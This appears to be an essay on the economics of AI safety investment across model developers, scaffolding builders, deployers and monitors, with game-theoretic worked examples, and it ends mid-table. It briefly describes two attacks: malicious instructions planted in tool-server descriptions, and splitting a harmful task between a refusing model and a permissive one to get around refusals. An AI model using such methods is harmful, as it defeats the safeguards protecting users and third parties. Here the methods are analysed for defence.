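# Who pays for safety in a layered AI system: free-riding and underinvestment among developers, scaffolding builders, deployers and monitors

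## The layers of an AI system and what safety costs at each

Most AI products pass through several organisations before anyone uses them. One company trains a general-purpose model, which can write, summarise and answer questions on almost any subject, and rents out access to it. Other companies build products around that model. Hospitals, shops and government offices then use those products, and sometimes hire another company to check the results. All of these organisations can spend money on making the product safer, but each has some reason to hope that another will do so instead. Economists have studied the same problem in pollution and computer security. Whether it leaves AI products less safe than they should be depends on what each organisation can do, what that costs, and what standard is used to judge how safe the products should be.

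For example, a clinic's doctors might use an assistant that listens to consultations and drafts the medical note. The *model developer* is the large organisation that trained the language model inside the assistant. The *scaffolding builder* is the software company that sells the assistant. It rents the model from the developer and pays by the amount of text processed. Scaffolding is the prompts, tools, memory and permissions that turn a general model into a particular product. The clinic is the *deployer*. It also buys a service from a *monitoring provider*, which compares each draft with the transcript of the consultation and flags anything that does not match.

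Doctors increasingly use products of this kind. Staff of Ontario's health ministry and health agency tested assistants from 20 vendors, and according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian policy institute, every one had at least one problem. More than half recorded incorrect medical information, such as wrong drugs, and 45 percent made something up. CP24 (2026), a Toronto news channel, describes drafts that referred a patient for therapy or ordered blood tests when nobody in the simulated recording had mentioned either. The results cover tools in use through summer 2025, so current ones may well do better. An invented order for a blood test is a good error to follow through the layers, because all four organisations could do something about it.

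### What each layer sees and can change

The model developer can intervene earliest. It can collect examples of faithful and unfaithful summaries, train the model on them, and test the result before release. However, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers know the limitations and failure modes of their models but not how anyone will use them. The developer in the example serves clinics, law firms and schoolchildren with the same model, and has no particular reason to know that in this product a stray line of text can lead to someone being stuck with a needle.

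The software company decides what the assistant may do. It writes the standing instructions that the model receives with every consultation, chooses which other systems the assistant can reach, and sets the points at which a human must approve. It could let the assistant write drafts but give it no access to the ordering system, so that an invented blood test stays a sentence in a note until a doctor acts on it. Its safety spending goes into designing such limits and into testing the whole product, which may behave differently from the model alone. It usually cannot look inside a rented model. Reed and colleagues add that companies in this position are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer, although they do the customising for the places where harm actually occurs. (They call this company the "deployer" and the clinic the "user", and the law has definitions of its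 own.)

The clinic's doctors were in the room, so they can tell most easily whether a note is right. The clinic can require them to read every draft before signing, keep logs to trace bad notes, train staff in the assistant's typical mistakes, or stop using the assistant. Learning what the other companies know is harder, and Reed and colleagues give several reasons. Companies further up the chain keep knowledge of risks to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality. They may not realise that they have created a risk. Some risks come from the interaction of parts that different companies made, so the first sign of trouble appears once the product is in use.

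The monitoring provider sees what passes through its filter, here the transcript and the draft, and can flag or block the draft. It cannot improve the model or make a tired doctor read the flag. Companies at this layer also sell tests and audits that buyers would struggle to run themselves. *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, written by doctors for Healthy Debate, says the most significant finding in Ontario was that the province's procurement agency had relied on vendors' reports about their own products without independent verification.

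Work at one layer is often meant to get people at another layer to do their part. The Ontario auditor recommended, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*, that the procurement agency require vendors to build in a control that forces users to attest that they have reviewed the note. The vendor would pay for a feature meant only to get the clinic's doctors to read the note.

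Real products show the same layers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent AI agents, which are products that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. One is Breeze, from HubSpot, a marketing and sales software company. Breeze runs on OpenAI's models and uses PurpleLlama, Meta's free set of safety tools, as a protective layer. An outside firm, PacketLabs, tested Breeze's security by attacking it. The business that buys Breeze decides which actions need approval. Approval is the default, but agents triggered by a change to a record can run without it. Staufer and colleagues conclude that neither the platform nor its business customer fully controls or sees what the other contributes.

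### What the spending consists of

Some safety spending happens once, regardless of how much the product is used afterwards. This includes collecting training examples, paying people to attack a model before release, and designing a set of permissions. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a mathematical model of one developer and several competing customers, which covers everyday errors but not catastrophes. In that model, safety investment is a fixed cost that rises in proportion to the number of training examples a company collects and does not depend on how much the product is later used.

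Other costs recur with every use. Each draft that the monitor checks takes computing power, and each draft that a doctor reads takes time. If careful reading takes a minute and a doctor sees 25 patients a day, the clinic loses 25 minutes of that doctor's day, and the loss grows in proportion to the number of patients. A fixed cost is spread more thinly as more clinics use the model. If the developer spent a million dollars on training that made invented orders rarer, and 10,000 clinics used the model, the cost would be 100 dollars per clinic.

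General training transfers imperfectly to a particular job, which is a reason not to leave everything to the developer despite that arithmetic. Tsoy represents this by counting a company's own examples in full and raising the developer's number of examples to a power between zero and one. With a power of one half, 10,000 of the developer's examples improve the assistant as much as 100 that the software company collected from real consultations.

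Safety can also reduce performance, a loss that machine-learning researchers call an alignment tax. A model trained to be careful about drugs might refuse to write down a dose that the patient really takes. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes a shop whose customer-service chatbot refuses reasonable questions about cleaning products or BB guns because the developer of the underlying model treats those topics as off limits. Customers get frustrated and leave, so the shop loses sales because of the developer's choice. Tsoy's model leaves out this loss because its companies have already chosen their balance between safety and usefulness, and more safety data only brings the product closer to that balance. This seems fair for a company tuning its own product, but it fits the shop rather badly because the developer chose the balance.

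### How many products rest on how few developers

One company can fill several of the four layers. OpenAI trains a model, builds ChatGPT Agent around it and runs the result, so it controls both model and scaffolding and can see how people use them. Staufer and colleagues note that this lets OpenAI, in principle, coordinate safety from end to end, which most developers of chat agents cannot do because they depend on someone else's model. Hopkins and colleagues find that the large cloud companies often supply the services in between as well, including monitoring. A company with two roles has less reason to shift a task from one to the other, since it pays either way.

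The developer layer is narrower than the others. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched for news and announcements about 36 model developers and used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents, dated from November 2022 to October 2026. They found about 9,700 organisations. The established ties between companies that concern AI models involve 1,204 companies, and the best-connected tenth of these account for 84.6 percent of the ties. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a common measure of concentration that adds up the squares of all the shares, is 0.036, about the same as for 28 companies with equal shares.

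These figures count documented relationships, so a billion-dollar contract can count as much as a small pilot. Cen and colleagues expect that shares of revenue would look more concentrated. However, their search probably overstates concentration because it starts from 36 developers and so is more likely to find relationships that involve them. They also report that concentration across the whole network has risen even as more companies joined it, but the evidence for this trend is weaker than the evidence for the level of concentration. The share of the top tenth and an index of inequality have both risen since the end of 2023, but so has the number of equal-sized companies that would give the same concentration, which points towards a wider spread.

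Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues documented run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, though the sample is small and favours well-known products. Nine of the 30 let customers choose between model developers, but switching usually takes substantial work. Hopkins and colleagues mention retraining, new evaluations and rebuilt workflows. A flaw or a repair in one model family therefore reaches many products at once.

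### Too little by whose measure?

A repair that spreads in this way has what economists call an *externality*, an effect on people whose gains and losses the decision-maker does not count. When the developer trains its model to stop inventing blood tests, every product built on the model improves. Unless the developer can charge for all the improvement, it will weigh only part of the benefit when deciding how much to spend. The shop's loss of customers is a harmful externality.

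*Free-riding* means investing less because another party's investment will protect you anyway. The clinic lets its doctors skim because it expects the monitor to catch errors, or the software company cuts its testing because the developer has already tested. How much parties can free-ride depends partly on whether anyone can exclude those who don't pay, which is possible with a club good but not with a public good. Cutting back is sometimes sensible, because there is little point in everyone else looking for an error that the developer has actually removed.

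To predict how much each company will spend on safety, theorists look for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no party could do better by changing only its own. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome, even for the companies. The parties may choose in turn. In Tsoy's model, for example, the developer first chooses its safety spending and then bargains with each customer over fees. The customers then choose their own safety spending and, finally, how much to sell. Each party takes into account how the later steps will go.

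Calling the outcome underinvestment therefore requires a benchmark. It could be the level of spending that maximizes the companies' combined profit, the level that maximizes that profit plus their customers' gains, or the level that is best for society as a whole, including people who neither sell nor buy the product. Tsoy uses the first two, calling them industry profit and market welfare, and in an appendix also subtracts the part of the harm from accidents to consumers that fines do not cover.

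The choice between them can reverse the conclusion. In a hypothetical example, two software companies sell rival note-taking assistants, and each can buy up to three rounds of safety testing at $10,000 a round. The invented figures below show the value, in thousands of dollars, of each additional round one company buys.

| Round | Costs saved and new sales | Profit taken from the rival | Gain to clinics | Harm that patients avoid |
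|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Second | 5 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Third | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 |

A company deciding for itself adds up the first two columns of figures. The first round is worth $20,000 to it, the second $12,000 and the third $6,000. Each round costs $10,000, so in equilibrium the company and its rival each buy two. But profit that one company takes from the other adds nothing to their joint profit, and without it the second round is worth only $5,000. Two rounds are therefore one too many for joint profit, and each company ends up $5,000 poorer than if both had stopped after the first. Including the clinics' gain raises the value of the second round to $11,000, which makes two rounds the right number. If the patients' gain is also included, the third round is worth $11,000 too, so two rounds are too few.

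The second column of figures represents what economists call business stealing. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance for the most advanced AI, weighs the overinvestment caused by business stealing against the underinvestment caused by spillovers and by companies' inability to collect the full value of what they create. It also treats accidents that hurt third parties as fundamentally different from accidents that hurt a company's own customers. The clinic, for example, can buy another assistant if it dislikes the one it has, but the patient never chose the assistant and can't respond by withholding a purchase.

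Tsoy finds a similar split in the full mathematical model. Competition generally pushes downstream companies to spend more on safety than is best for industry profit, while the developer may spend less. Counting more of the harm can lower the best level of safety spending. In Tsoy's appendix, safer models have lower accident costs, so companies sell more of the product, and every sale carries some harm that training cannot remove. If that remaining harm is large enough, the best level of spending is lower than when only companies' profits and customers' purchases count.

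## Is safety a public good across the layers?

A company can free-ride only on protection that reaches it without payment. Economists use two tests for whether this can happen. A good is *rival* if one party's use leaves less for others, as with an hour of a security engineer's time. It is *excludable* if the supplier can withhold it from those who don't pay. Private goods are both rival and excludable, and public goods are neither. Club goods, such as a subscription television channel, are excludable but not rival.

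Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, ask whether the idea of a public good helps the world deal with advanced AI, and look for lessons in climate change, nuclear safety and global health. Among the companies behind a single product, whether safety is a public good depends on the safety measure.

### What others can use without paying

When the developer trains its model to stop inventing blood tests, one clinic's use of the improvement doesn't reduce what is available to the next. But the developer rents out access and can cut off a company that doesn't pay, so the improvement is a club good. In Tsoy's mathematical model, the developer's training helps every downstream company, while a downstream company's own training helps only itself. A software company can't save money by renting the model without the safety training, so what the developer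 earns from safety depends on how far it can raise the general fee. A developer that lets anyone download its model gives up that fee, as Meta does with the free safety tools that HubSpot uses in Breeze.

The clinic's own access controls are mostly a private good. A rule that only senior doctors can approve the assistant's orders protects the clinic and its patients, but not other clinics. Backups are private in the same way. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Secure or Insure?*, separate *protection*, which makes a successful attack less likely, from *self-insurance*, which makes the loss smaller. In most of their models of computer networks, everyone shares the protection, but each party's backups work for that party regardless of what the others do. The two interact because the expected loss in their formula is the product of the chance of an attack, the size of the loss, the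 share that backups don't cover, and the chance that protection fails. A company whose backups recover 90 percent of the loss therefore has only a tenth as much incentive to pay for shared protection as it would without backups.

Findings about flaws become a public good when someone publishes them. Suppose the software company discovers a phrase that reliably makes the model invent orders. If it publishes the phrase, its competitors can test for it the next day at no charge, although the software company paid for all the work. Until it publishes, it can exclude competitors from the finding, and it may prefer to fix its own product quietly and keep the advantage. Publication can also harm others, because attackers can read the report before everyone has fixed the flaw.

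Lower risk to people outside the chain of contracts is a public good in the full sense. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a survey of security problems among interacting AI agents, predicts that companies will systematically underinvest in it, because most of the benefit of monitoring, restrictive protocols and audits goes to companies other than the one that pays. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists, reach a similar conclusion in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, using a mathematical model of many AI agents that share one underlying model and depend on one another. In their model, when failures can spread between agents, each party spends too little on prevention, and the shortfall is proportional to how far the failures can spread. They call the paper preliminary and its numbers illustrative, so it gives a reason to expect a shortfall but does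 not estimate its size.

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) cites Ayres and Levitt's estimate that people who buy LoJack, a hidden device for tracing stolen cars, receive less than 10 percent of its total benefit. Thieves can't tell which cars have LoJack, so it discourages them from stealing cars without it, too.

A visible burglar alarm has the opposite effect, because it sends the burglar next door. Grossklags and colleagues model an attacker who always picks the least protected target. They find that the parties usually spend more on protection than is best for them together, because each tries to stay slightly better protected than the weakest. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a study of AI and the cybersecurity arms race, also cites earlier work in which such targeting can reverse the usual finding of underinvestment. So for attacks, unlike accidents, it matters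 whether the attacker can see the safety measure and go elsewhere.

### Sum, minimum or maximum

How much each company will contribute to a shared benefit depends partly on how their efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that sometimes only the smallest or largest contribution to a public good counts, whereas economists had traditionally assumed that contributions add up. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the idea to computer systems and illustrated it with a city's walls. Protection depends on *total effort* if a wall's strength comes from its builders' combined work, on the *weakest link* if attackers can climb over at the lowest point, and on the *best shot* if the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

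In Varian's model, two parties choose efforts x₁ and x₂. A function F combines the efforts by taking their sum, minimum or maximum, and P turns the result into the probability that the system works. Party 1 values a working system at v₁ and pays c₁ for each unit of effort, so its expected payoff is

P(F(x₁, x₂)) · v₁ − c₁ · x₁

and party 2's payoff has the same form. Each extra unit of effort raises the probability by less than the one before. A party therefore keeps adding effort until another unit would cost more than it is worth to that party. The joint optimum counts both parties' stakes, but not the patient's.

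As an invented example, suppose P = 1 − e^(−F), so each unit of combined effort removes about 63 percent of the remaining failures. A unit costs either party 1. A working system is worth 10 to the developer and 5 to the deployer, perhaps because a scandal would lose the developer customers everywhere. Acting alone, the developer would stop at 2.30 units and the deployer at 1.61, the natural logarithms of 10 and 5, because further effort would cost more than the benefit it brought them.

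| Arrangement | Developer's effort | Deployer's effort | Reliability | Combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort, both choose at once | 2.30 | 0 | 0.90 | 11.20 |
| Total effort, developer chooses first | 0 | 1.61 | 0.80 | 10.39 |
| Total effort, joint optimum | 2.71 between them | | 0.93 | 11.29 |
| Weakest link, best equilibrium | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0.80 | 8.78 |
| Weakest link, joint optimum | 2.01 | 2.01 | 0.87 | 8.97 |

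Under total effort, the deployer is willing to raise the sum only to 1.61, while the developer is willing to raise it to 2.30. If they choose at the same time, the developer supplies all 2.30 units and the deployer supplies nothing. Varian shows more generally that the party with the highest ratio of stake to cost supplies all the effort and everyone else free-rides.

The deployer free-rides completely, yet the result is only three percentage points below the optimum, and the combined payoff is almost as high. Complete free-riding can therefore occur without serious underinvestment. The result would be worse if the costs differed, because the party with the most at stake might do work that another could do more cheaply. Varian considers fines as a way to shift the effort to the party with lower costs.

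### What happens when the developer moves first

Developers usually train a model before other companies build on it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) assumes the same order, with each specialist company investing after the general developer. In the example, moving first lets the developer leave safety to the deployer. If the developer supplies 2.30 units itself, its payoff is 10 × 0.90 − 2.30 = 6.70. If it supplies nothing, the deployer will supply 1.61 to protect its own stake of 5, and the developer's payoff is 10 × 0.80 = 8. So the developer supplies nothing, and the failure rate doubles from 10 to 20 percent.

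Doing only part of the work wouldn't help the developer either. If it supplied one unit of effort, the deployer would cut its own effort by one unit and the total would still be 1.61. The developer would do the work itself only if its stake were about 20, four times the deployer's. According to Varian, having one party move first never raises reliability under total effort and may lower it. If one party must move first, it is better to choose the one with the lower ratio of stake to cost. Here that is the deployer, which would then supply nothing, and the developer would supply 2.30.

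This gives some reason to worry about AI products in which the developer has more to lose than its customers. But it depends on the developer being unable to reverse its choice. When both parties choose at once, the developer can't credibly threaten to do nothing, because everyone knows it would rather fix the system than see it fail. If it releases an unsafe model first, it has carried out the threat before the deployer chooses. A developer that can update the model every few weeks hasn't committed itself in this way, so a deployer might wait for the next version. The example also leaves out fees, through which customers can reward the developer for safety.

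Moving in turn helps more under weakest link. Neither party wants to exceed the other's effort, since the excess would achieve nothing. When they choose simultaneously, any equal pair of efforts from zero to 1.61 is therefore an equilibrium, including zero effort by both. If the developer goes first, it can supply 1.61 and rely on the deployer to match it. Varian finds that the best of the simultaneous equilibria is then the only outcome.

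That outcome is still below the optimum of 2.01, because the deployer's smaller stake sets the limit. If both moved up to 2.01, the developer would gain 0.26 and the deployer would lose 0.07, so the developer could pay the deployer for the extra care and still be better off. Reliability at the optimum is lower than under total effort because every improvement requires effort from both parties.

Under best shot, the example has two equilibria, even when both parties choose at once. Varian treats best shot as equivalent to total effort, with only the party that has the highest ratio of stake to cost contributing. That is one equilibrium, in which the developer supplies 2.30. In the other, the deployer supplies only 1.61 and the developer nothing, so the party with less at stake can end up doing all the work. Under total effort, the developer would add the missing 0.69, for a payoff of 8.31.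 Under best shot, it can't add to the deployer's work and would have to supply the full 2.30 itself, for a payoff of 6.70, when doing nothing gives it 8.

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the patterns in experiments where participants moved in turn. In theory, free-riding should be lowest under weakest link and highest under best shot, and the results strongly confirmed this. They were also trying to explain why people free-ride far less than traditional theory predicts. The prediction that one party does everything is therefore probably too extreme, although companies that track their finances may come closer to it than people in experiments.

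### More parties, and parties that know less

A popular model has thousands of downstream companies, so an example with two parties may be too small. Suppose instead that there are any number of parties, each with a stake of 5, and that a unit of effort still costs 1. Under total effort, the equilibrium sum of efforts stays at 1.61 however many parties there are, because beyond that point more effort is worth less to any one party than it costs. The optimal sum rises with the number of parties, since they all benefit from the same effort. It is 2.30 for two parties and 4.61 for twenty. Optimal reliability therefore rises from 90 to 99 percent, while equilibrium reliability stays at 80 percent.

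When safety depends on the weakest link, identical parties can reach the joint optimum whatever their number, because each party's cost and benefit equal the group's average. But real companies differ. Varian considers parties with equal stakes whose costs are drawn from a distribution. As their number grows, the lowest cost among them is likely to fall, which helps when safety depends on total effort. The highest cost is likely to rise, which hurts when safety depends on the weakest link.

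The parties may not know each other's costs either. A clinic can hardly judge what another round of testing would cost the software company. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg study the weakest-link case when each party knows only its own costs. They find several equilibria, and even the best is inefficient, so the result for identical parties doesn't carry over.

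Some of the trouble comes from assuming that only the lowest contribution matters. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) covers intermediate cases, in which low contributions matter more than high ones but the high ones still count. These "weaker-link" goods have only one equilibrium, so the parties can't get stuck in a bad one merely because each expects the other to do little. The safety of many AI products is probably a weaker-link good, since careful permissions can limit but not eliminate the damage from a badly trained model.

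### When a neighbour's weakness lowers the return on care

In Varian's model the parties share one system. Companies can also own separate systems that put each other at risk, a situation Kunreuther and Heal call *interdependent security*. They began with the example of airlines deciding whether to screen luggage. Screening stops a bomb in a bag that the airline checks in itself, but not one in a bag that arrives from another airline.

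Their numerical example has two airlines. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20 percent chance that a loss of 1,000 starts with its own bags. If its neighbour doesn't screen, it also has a 10 percent chance of receiving the loss from the neighbour, whether or not it screens its own bags. Screening costs 185. If the neighbour screens, screening avoids an expected loss of 200, so it is worthwhile. If the neighbour doesn't, screening is worth only 180, because in one case out of ten the loss would have come from the neighbour anyway, and doing nothing is cheaper.

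The airlines are in equilibrium if both screen or if neither does. If neither does, each has an expected loss of 280, which is 95 more than the 185 that screening costs. Each needs only some assurance that the other will screen. If screening cost between 200 and 280, assurance would no longer be enough. Both would still be better off if both screened, but each would do better by leaving it to the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, with free-riding in the ordinary sense. At 185, the problem is different, because a company neglects safety when its neighbour's neglect has made safety less useful.

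How much less useful protection becomes depends on how the harm spreads. A bomb explodes once, and a transferred bag goes to only one airline. With ten airlines and the same chances, screening is still worth 181 to an airline when none of the others screens. A computer virus, however, can copy itself to every machine on a network. Kunreuther and Heal's formula for computers, applied to the same figures, gives protection a value of 180 with one unprotected neighbour, about 77 with nine and about 1 with 49. The incentive to protect a machine shrinks towards zero as the number of unprotected neighbours grows.

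AI agents that exchange messages, files and tools seem closer to the computers. A clinic that limits its own assistant gains less from doing so if the assistant reads instructions written by a hundred carelessly run agents elsewhere. Investment by some parties can also make it worthwhile for the rest to invest, which is called *tipping*. Heal and Kunreuther's *You Only Die Once* (2003) extends the analysis to parties with different costs and risks and sets out conditions for tipping. A large developer or cloud company might be able to start it, but whether any of them meets the conditions depends on costs and infection rates that nobody has published.

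Economists call efforts *complements* if one party's care raises the value of the other's, as with the airlines, and *substitutes* if it lowers that value. Kunreuther and Heal give vaccination as an example of substitutes. If a disease can come only from an infected person and everyone else has been vaccinated, the last person has little reason to get the vaccine. A promise to be careful therefore gives others more reason to take care when efforts are complements and less when they are substitutes.

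*How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) presents a simple model of substitutes, where either of two independent measures is enough to protect a system. Suppose protection is worth 100 to each party, and a measure that works with probability x costs 100x². In equilibrium, each party chooses a probability of one third, so the system is safe 56 percent of the time and each party's payoff is 44. If each instead assumed that the other would do nothing, both would choose one half, making the system safe 75 percent of the time and raising each payoff to 50. Mistrust makes both better off here because neither relies on the other. If protection is worth enough compared with its cost, there are also equilibria in which one party provides all the protection.

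### Which pattern fits which harm

None of these economists measured how efforts combine in an AI product, so matching their patterns to particular harms takes judgement. Varian's examples are city walls and computer systems, and Tsoy's formula for combining training data comes from learning theory. One product can also fit different patterns for different harms.

Everyday errors such as invented blood tests are closest to total effort, since Tsoy adds the developer's discounted training examples to the downstream software company's own. Suppose the software company wants the equivalent of 300 of its own examples. With a square-root discount, 10,000 examples from the developer count as 100, and the software company collects the other 200. If the developer collects 40,000, the software company collects only 100. The developer's extra work saves its customer money, which may be worthwhile,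 but it doesn't make the assistant safer.

Checking drafts follows nearly the same pattern. If the monitor misses 20 percent of errors and the doctor independently misses 20 percent, 4 percent get through both. Multiplying the chances of failure is equivalent to adding efforts in the example with stakes of 10 and 5. The independence is doubtful, since a doctor who trusts the monitor may read less carefully, and two monitors built on the same model may miss the same errors. Nagaraj and Lee show mathematically that when monitors share a source of error, adding more copies reduces the independent part of the error but not the shared part.

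Attacks on connected agents are nearer to weakest-link or interdependent security. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* gives the example of a server that supplies tools to AI agents. If someone plants malicious instructions in its tool descriptions, every agent that connects to it is at risk. A single deployer that runs unaudited agents can likewise contaminate a shared space. The survey infers that good behaviour by the major companies won't be enough, and that regulators can't focus only on them. This seems right where agents trust whatever they receive. It is less convincing where a scaffolding builder isolates each tool and gives it few permissions, because one bad server then does limited damage and the builder's effort still improves security.

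Monitoring can't replace prevention when an action is irreversible. Nagaraj and Lee consider an action that is complete the moment it begins, so a monitor learns of it too late. If such disasters arrive at a constant rate Λ, the chance of at least one within time T is 1 − e^(−ΛT), whatever the monitor does. At a rate of one per hundred years, the chance over ten years is 9.5 percent. Only removing the dangerous action lowers this chance. Nagaraj and Lee give the examples of trading systems that reject oversized orders before they reach the market and coding agents that have no power to change production files.

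For these harms, prevention looks like a best-shot good. If the software company gives the assistant no access to the ordering system, the clinic gains nothing by blocking the same access again. The deployer's reading and the monitor's flags don't count toward prevention, however much anyone spends on them.

As Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge, the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that nobody has time to react. If an order takes an hour to go through and someone can cancel it, monitoring becomes useful again, which is why they count a compulsory delay as prevention. There is usually time to cancel a blood test before anyone draws blood. The software company can therefore either remove the action or slow it down, and slowing it down gives the clinic and the monitoring provider a useful role.

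Searching for unknown flaws also resembles best shot, since finding the same flaw again adds little once somebody has published it. It is most efficient for whoever can search most cheaply to do it. But the developer, the software company and the clinic may each wait for another to pay, or the one with least at stake may do a modest search and the others may do no more.

Deliberate misuse can fit more than one of these patterns. Within one product, either the model's refusal or the filter's block may be enough to stop a request, so the two are substitutes. Across products, the effect of a careful developer's safeguards depends on those of a careless one. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes research by Jones and colleagues in which an attacker splits a harmful task between two models. A capable model that refuses harmful requests does the difficult steps, which look innocent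 on their own, and a weaker, more permissive model does the easy but malicious ones. Neither could have caused the harm alone. More refusal training on the capable model does little to prevent this, because that model never receives a request it would have reason to refuse.

Each of these classifications can also change when someone alters the product. If the software company's adaptations weaken the developer's safety training, the developer's effort no longer adds to the software company's as Tsoy assumes. Safety that seemed to depend on total effort then depends more on the weakest link, and the developer has less reason to invest.

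## One model developer and one downstream company: a game of shared revenue

In Varian's model, each party's stake in a working system is fixed in advance. The companies behind an AI product get their stakes from its sales, so what each gains from safety depends on how they divide the revenue. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, by Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, models a developer and a downstream company that share revenue, and adds a regulator who sets a minimum safety standard for one or both. In this model, a standard for the downstream company alone can make the product less safe than it would be with no standard.

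### The moves and the payoffs

The regulator moves first and announces any standards. The two companies then agree on how to split the revenue. Next, the developer builds the model and brings it to some level of safety. The downstream company sees that level and adapts the model to its own market, which can raise safety further but can't lower it. The product then goes on sale and the companies divide the revenue as agreed. Either company can walk away, in which case neither earns anything.

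In the simplest version, safety is a single number with no natural unit. Call the level that the developer reaches s₀ and the level of the finished product s₁. Each unit of final safety brings in revenue r, of which the developer receives a share δ (delta) and the downstream company the rest. The payoffs are

Developer: δ · r · s₁ − c₀ · s₀²

Downstream company: (1 − δ) · r · s₁ − c₁ · (s₁ − s₀)²

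where c₀ and c₁ say how expensive safety is for each company. The downstream company pays only for what it adds to the developer's work. Because the costs are squared, each further improvement costs more than the one before, and an improvement twice as large costs four times as much.

Economists solve such a game by backward induction, starting from the last move and working backwards. Suppose the developer has already reached safety level s₀. Another unit of safety would bring the downstream company (1 − δ) · r in revenue and cost it 2c₁ times the amount it has already added. The company adds safety until the two are equal, at (1 − δ) · r / (2c₁). The developer can work this out in advance. It weighs its own share of revenue against its own cost in the same way and stops at δ · r / (2c₀).

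Every unit of safety earns the same revenue, so neither company's best choice depends on what the other does, unlike in the earlier example of total effort. Without regulation, the developer therefore gains nothing by moving first.

If r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the downstream company raises it to 0.5. The product earns 0.5, so each company receives 0.25. Each spends 0.0625 (the square of the 0.25 it added to safety) and keeps 0.1875.

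Both companies would do better if each added 0.5. Final safety would then be 1 and the product would earn 1. Each company would receive 0.5, spend 0.25 and keep 0.25, a third more than before. No other pair of efforts gives them a higher combined payoff.

### Why a promise to do more fails

The companies might promise beforehand to add 0.5 each. Suppose the developer keeps its promise. If the downstream company also keeps its promise, it earns 0.25. If it adds only 0.25 instead, final safety is 0.75, and it receives 0.375 and spends 0.0625, leaving it 0.3125. So it breaks the promise, and the developer earns 0.125, less than if neither had promised anything. The developer can foresee this, so, as the June 2025 version of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* points out, it will break the agreement before the downstream company has its turn.

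This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the airlines' when screening costs more than 200. It is also close to a general result by the economist Bengt Holmström. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) considers people who produce something together and share all the proceeds, when nobody can verify how much each contributed. For the members to put in the effort that is best for the team, each would need to gain the full value of any extra output. But if one member receives the whole of an extra dollar, nothing remains for the others. Holmström showed that no rule for dividing all the proceeds solves this problem. In the example, each company receives half the value of what it adds and puts in half the effort that would be best for the two together.

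Holmström's solution was to make the team pay an outsider when output falls short. A regulator's fine can do something similar. This case differs from Holmström's, though, because the downstream company sees how safe the developer's model is before it invests, and a better contract might make use of that. Laufer and colleagues suggest that their results can be read as showing that a fixed percentage split is a poor contract for these companies. They leave other contracts to later work.

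### How a weak standard lowers safety

Now suppose a regulator requires the downstream company to bring the finished product to at least 0.4. This standard changes what happens if the developer neglects safety, even though the product already reaches 0.5.

Without the standard, if the developer did nothing, the downstream company would still add its usual 0.25. The product would earn 0.25 and the developer would receive 0.125, less than the 0.1875 it can earn by contributing. With the standard, the downstream company has to raise safety to 0.4 by itself if the developer does nothing. The developer then receives 0.2 without spending anything, so it does nothing. The downstream company receives 0.2, spends 0.16 and keeps 0.04, which is still more than the zero it would earn by leaving the market. Final safety is 0.4, down from 0.5 without the standard.

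The standard protects the developer from most of the consequences of its neglect. The developer loses 0.05 in revenue and saves 0.0625 in costs. The downstream company adds 0.4 instead of 0.25, but the extra 0.15 replaces only part of the 0.25 that the developer has withdrawn.

Whether this happens depends on the level of the standard. A developer that does nothing receives half the standard, which exceeds 0.1875 once the standard is above 0.375. A lower standard changes nothing. Standards between 0.375 and 0.5 reduce safety, and the largest drop, a quarter, comes just above 0.375. At exactly 0.5 the product is as safe as it was without regulation, but the downstream company does all the safety work and earns nothing.

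A standard above 0.5 can't backfire in this sense. If the downstream company complies, final safety is at least as high as the standard, which is higher than the level the companies would have reached without regulation. Laufer and colleagues prove this for the model in general, so a regulator who knows the unregulated level can avoid backfiring by setting the standard above it. The backfiring result therefore depends on the regulation being weak, as the paper's title specifies. People can easily miss this condition when they summarise the paper as showing that regulating applications makes AI less safe.

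The unregulated level of safety can change, however. Suppose the regulator sets a standard of 0.55, above the unregulated level of 0.5, and safety work then becomes a fifth cheaper for both companies. Without a standard, they would now reach 0.625. With the standard still at 0.55, the developer does better by dropping to zero and letting the downstream company stop at 0.55. The standard raised safety when it was new but would now lower it.

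Laufer explains the mechanism to a general audience in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* One of his examples, a company that adapts a general model to summarise doctors' notes, is close to the clinic's assistant. He also imagines a rule that requires restaurants, but not their suppliers, to inspect every ingredient. The suppliers might then relax their own checks because the restaurants will inspect the food. The comparison illustrates free-riding well, but free-riding doesn't necessarily make the food less safe. If the required inspection is stricter than the suppliers' and restaurants' earlier checks combined, the food will be safer even if the suppliers do less.

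### Who gains from which standard

The same calculation gives the outcome for other standards. All the rows below use the simple example with an even split.

| Minimum standard | Developer reaches | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Downstream company's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
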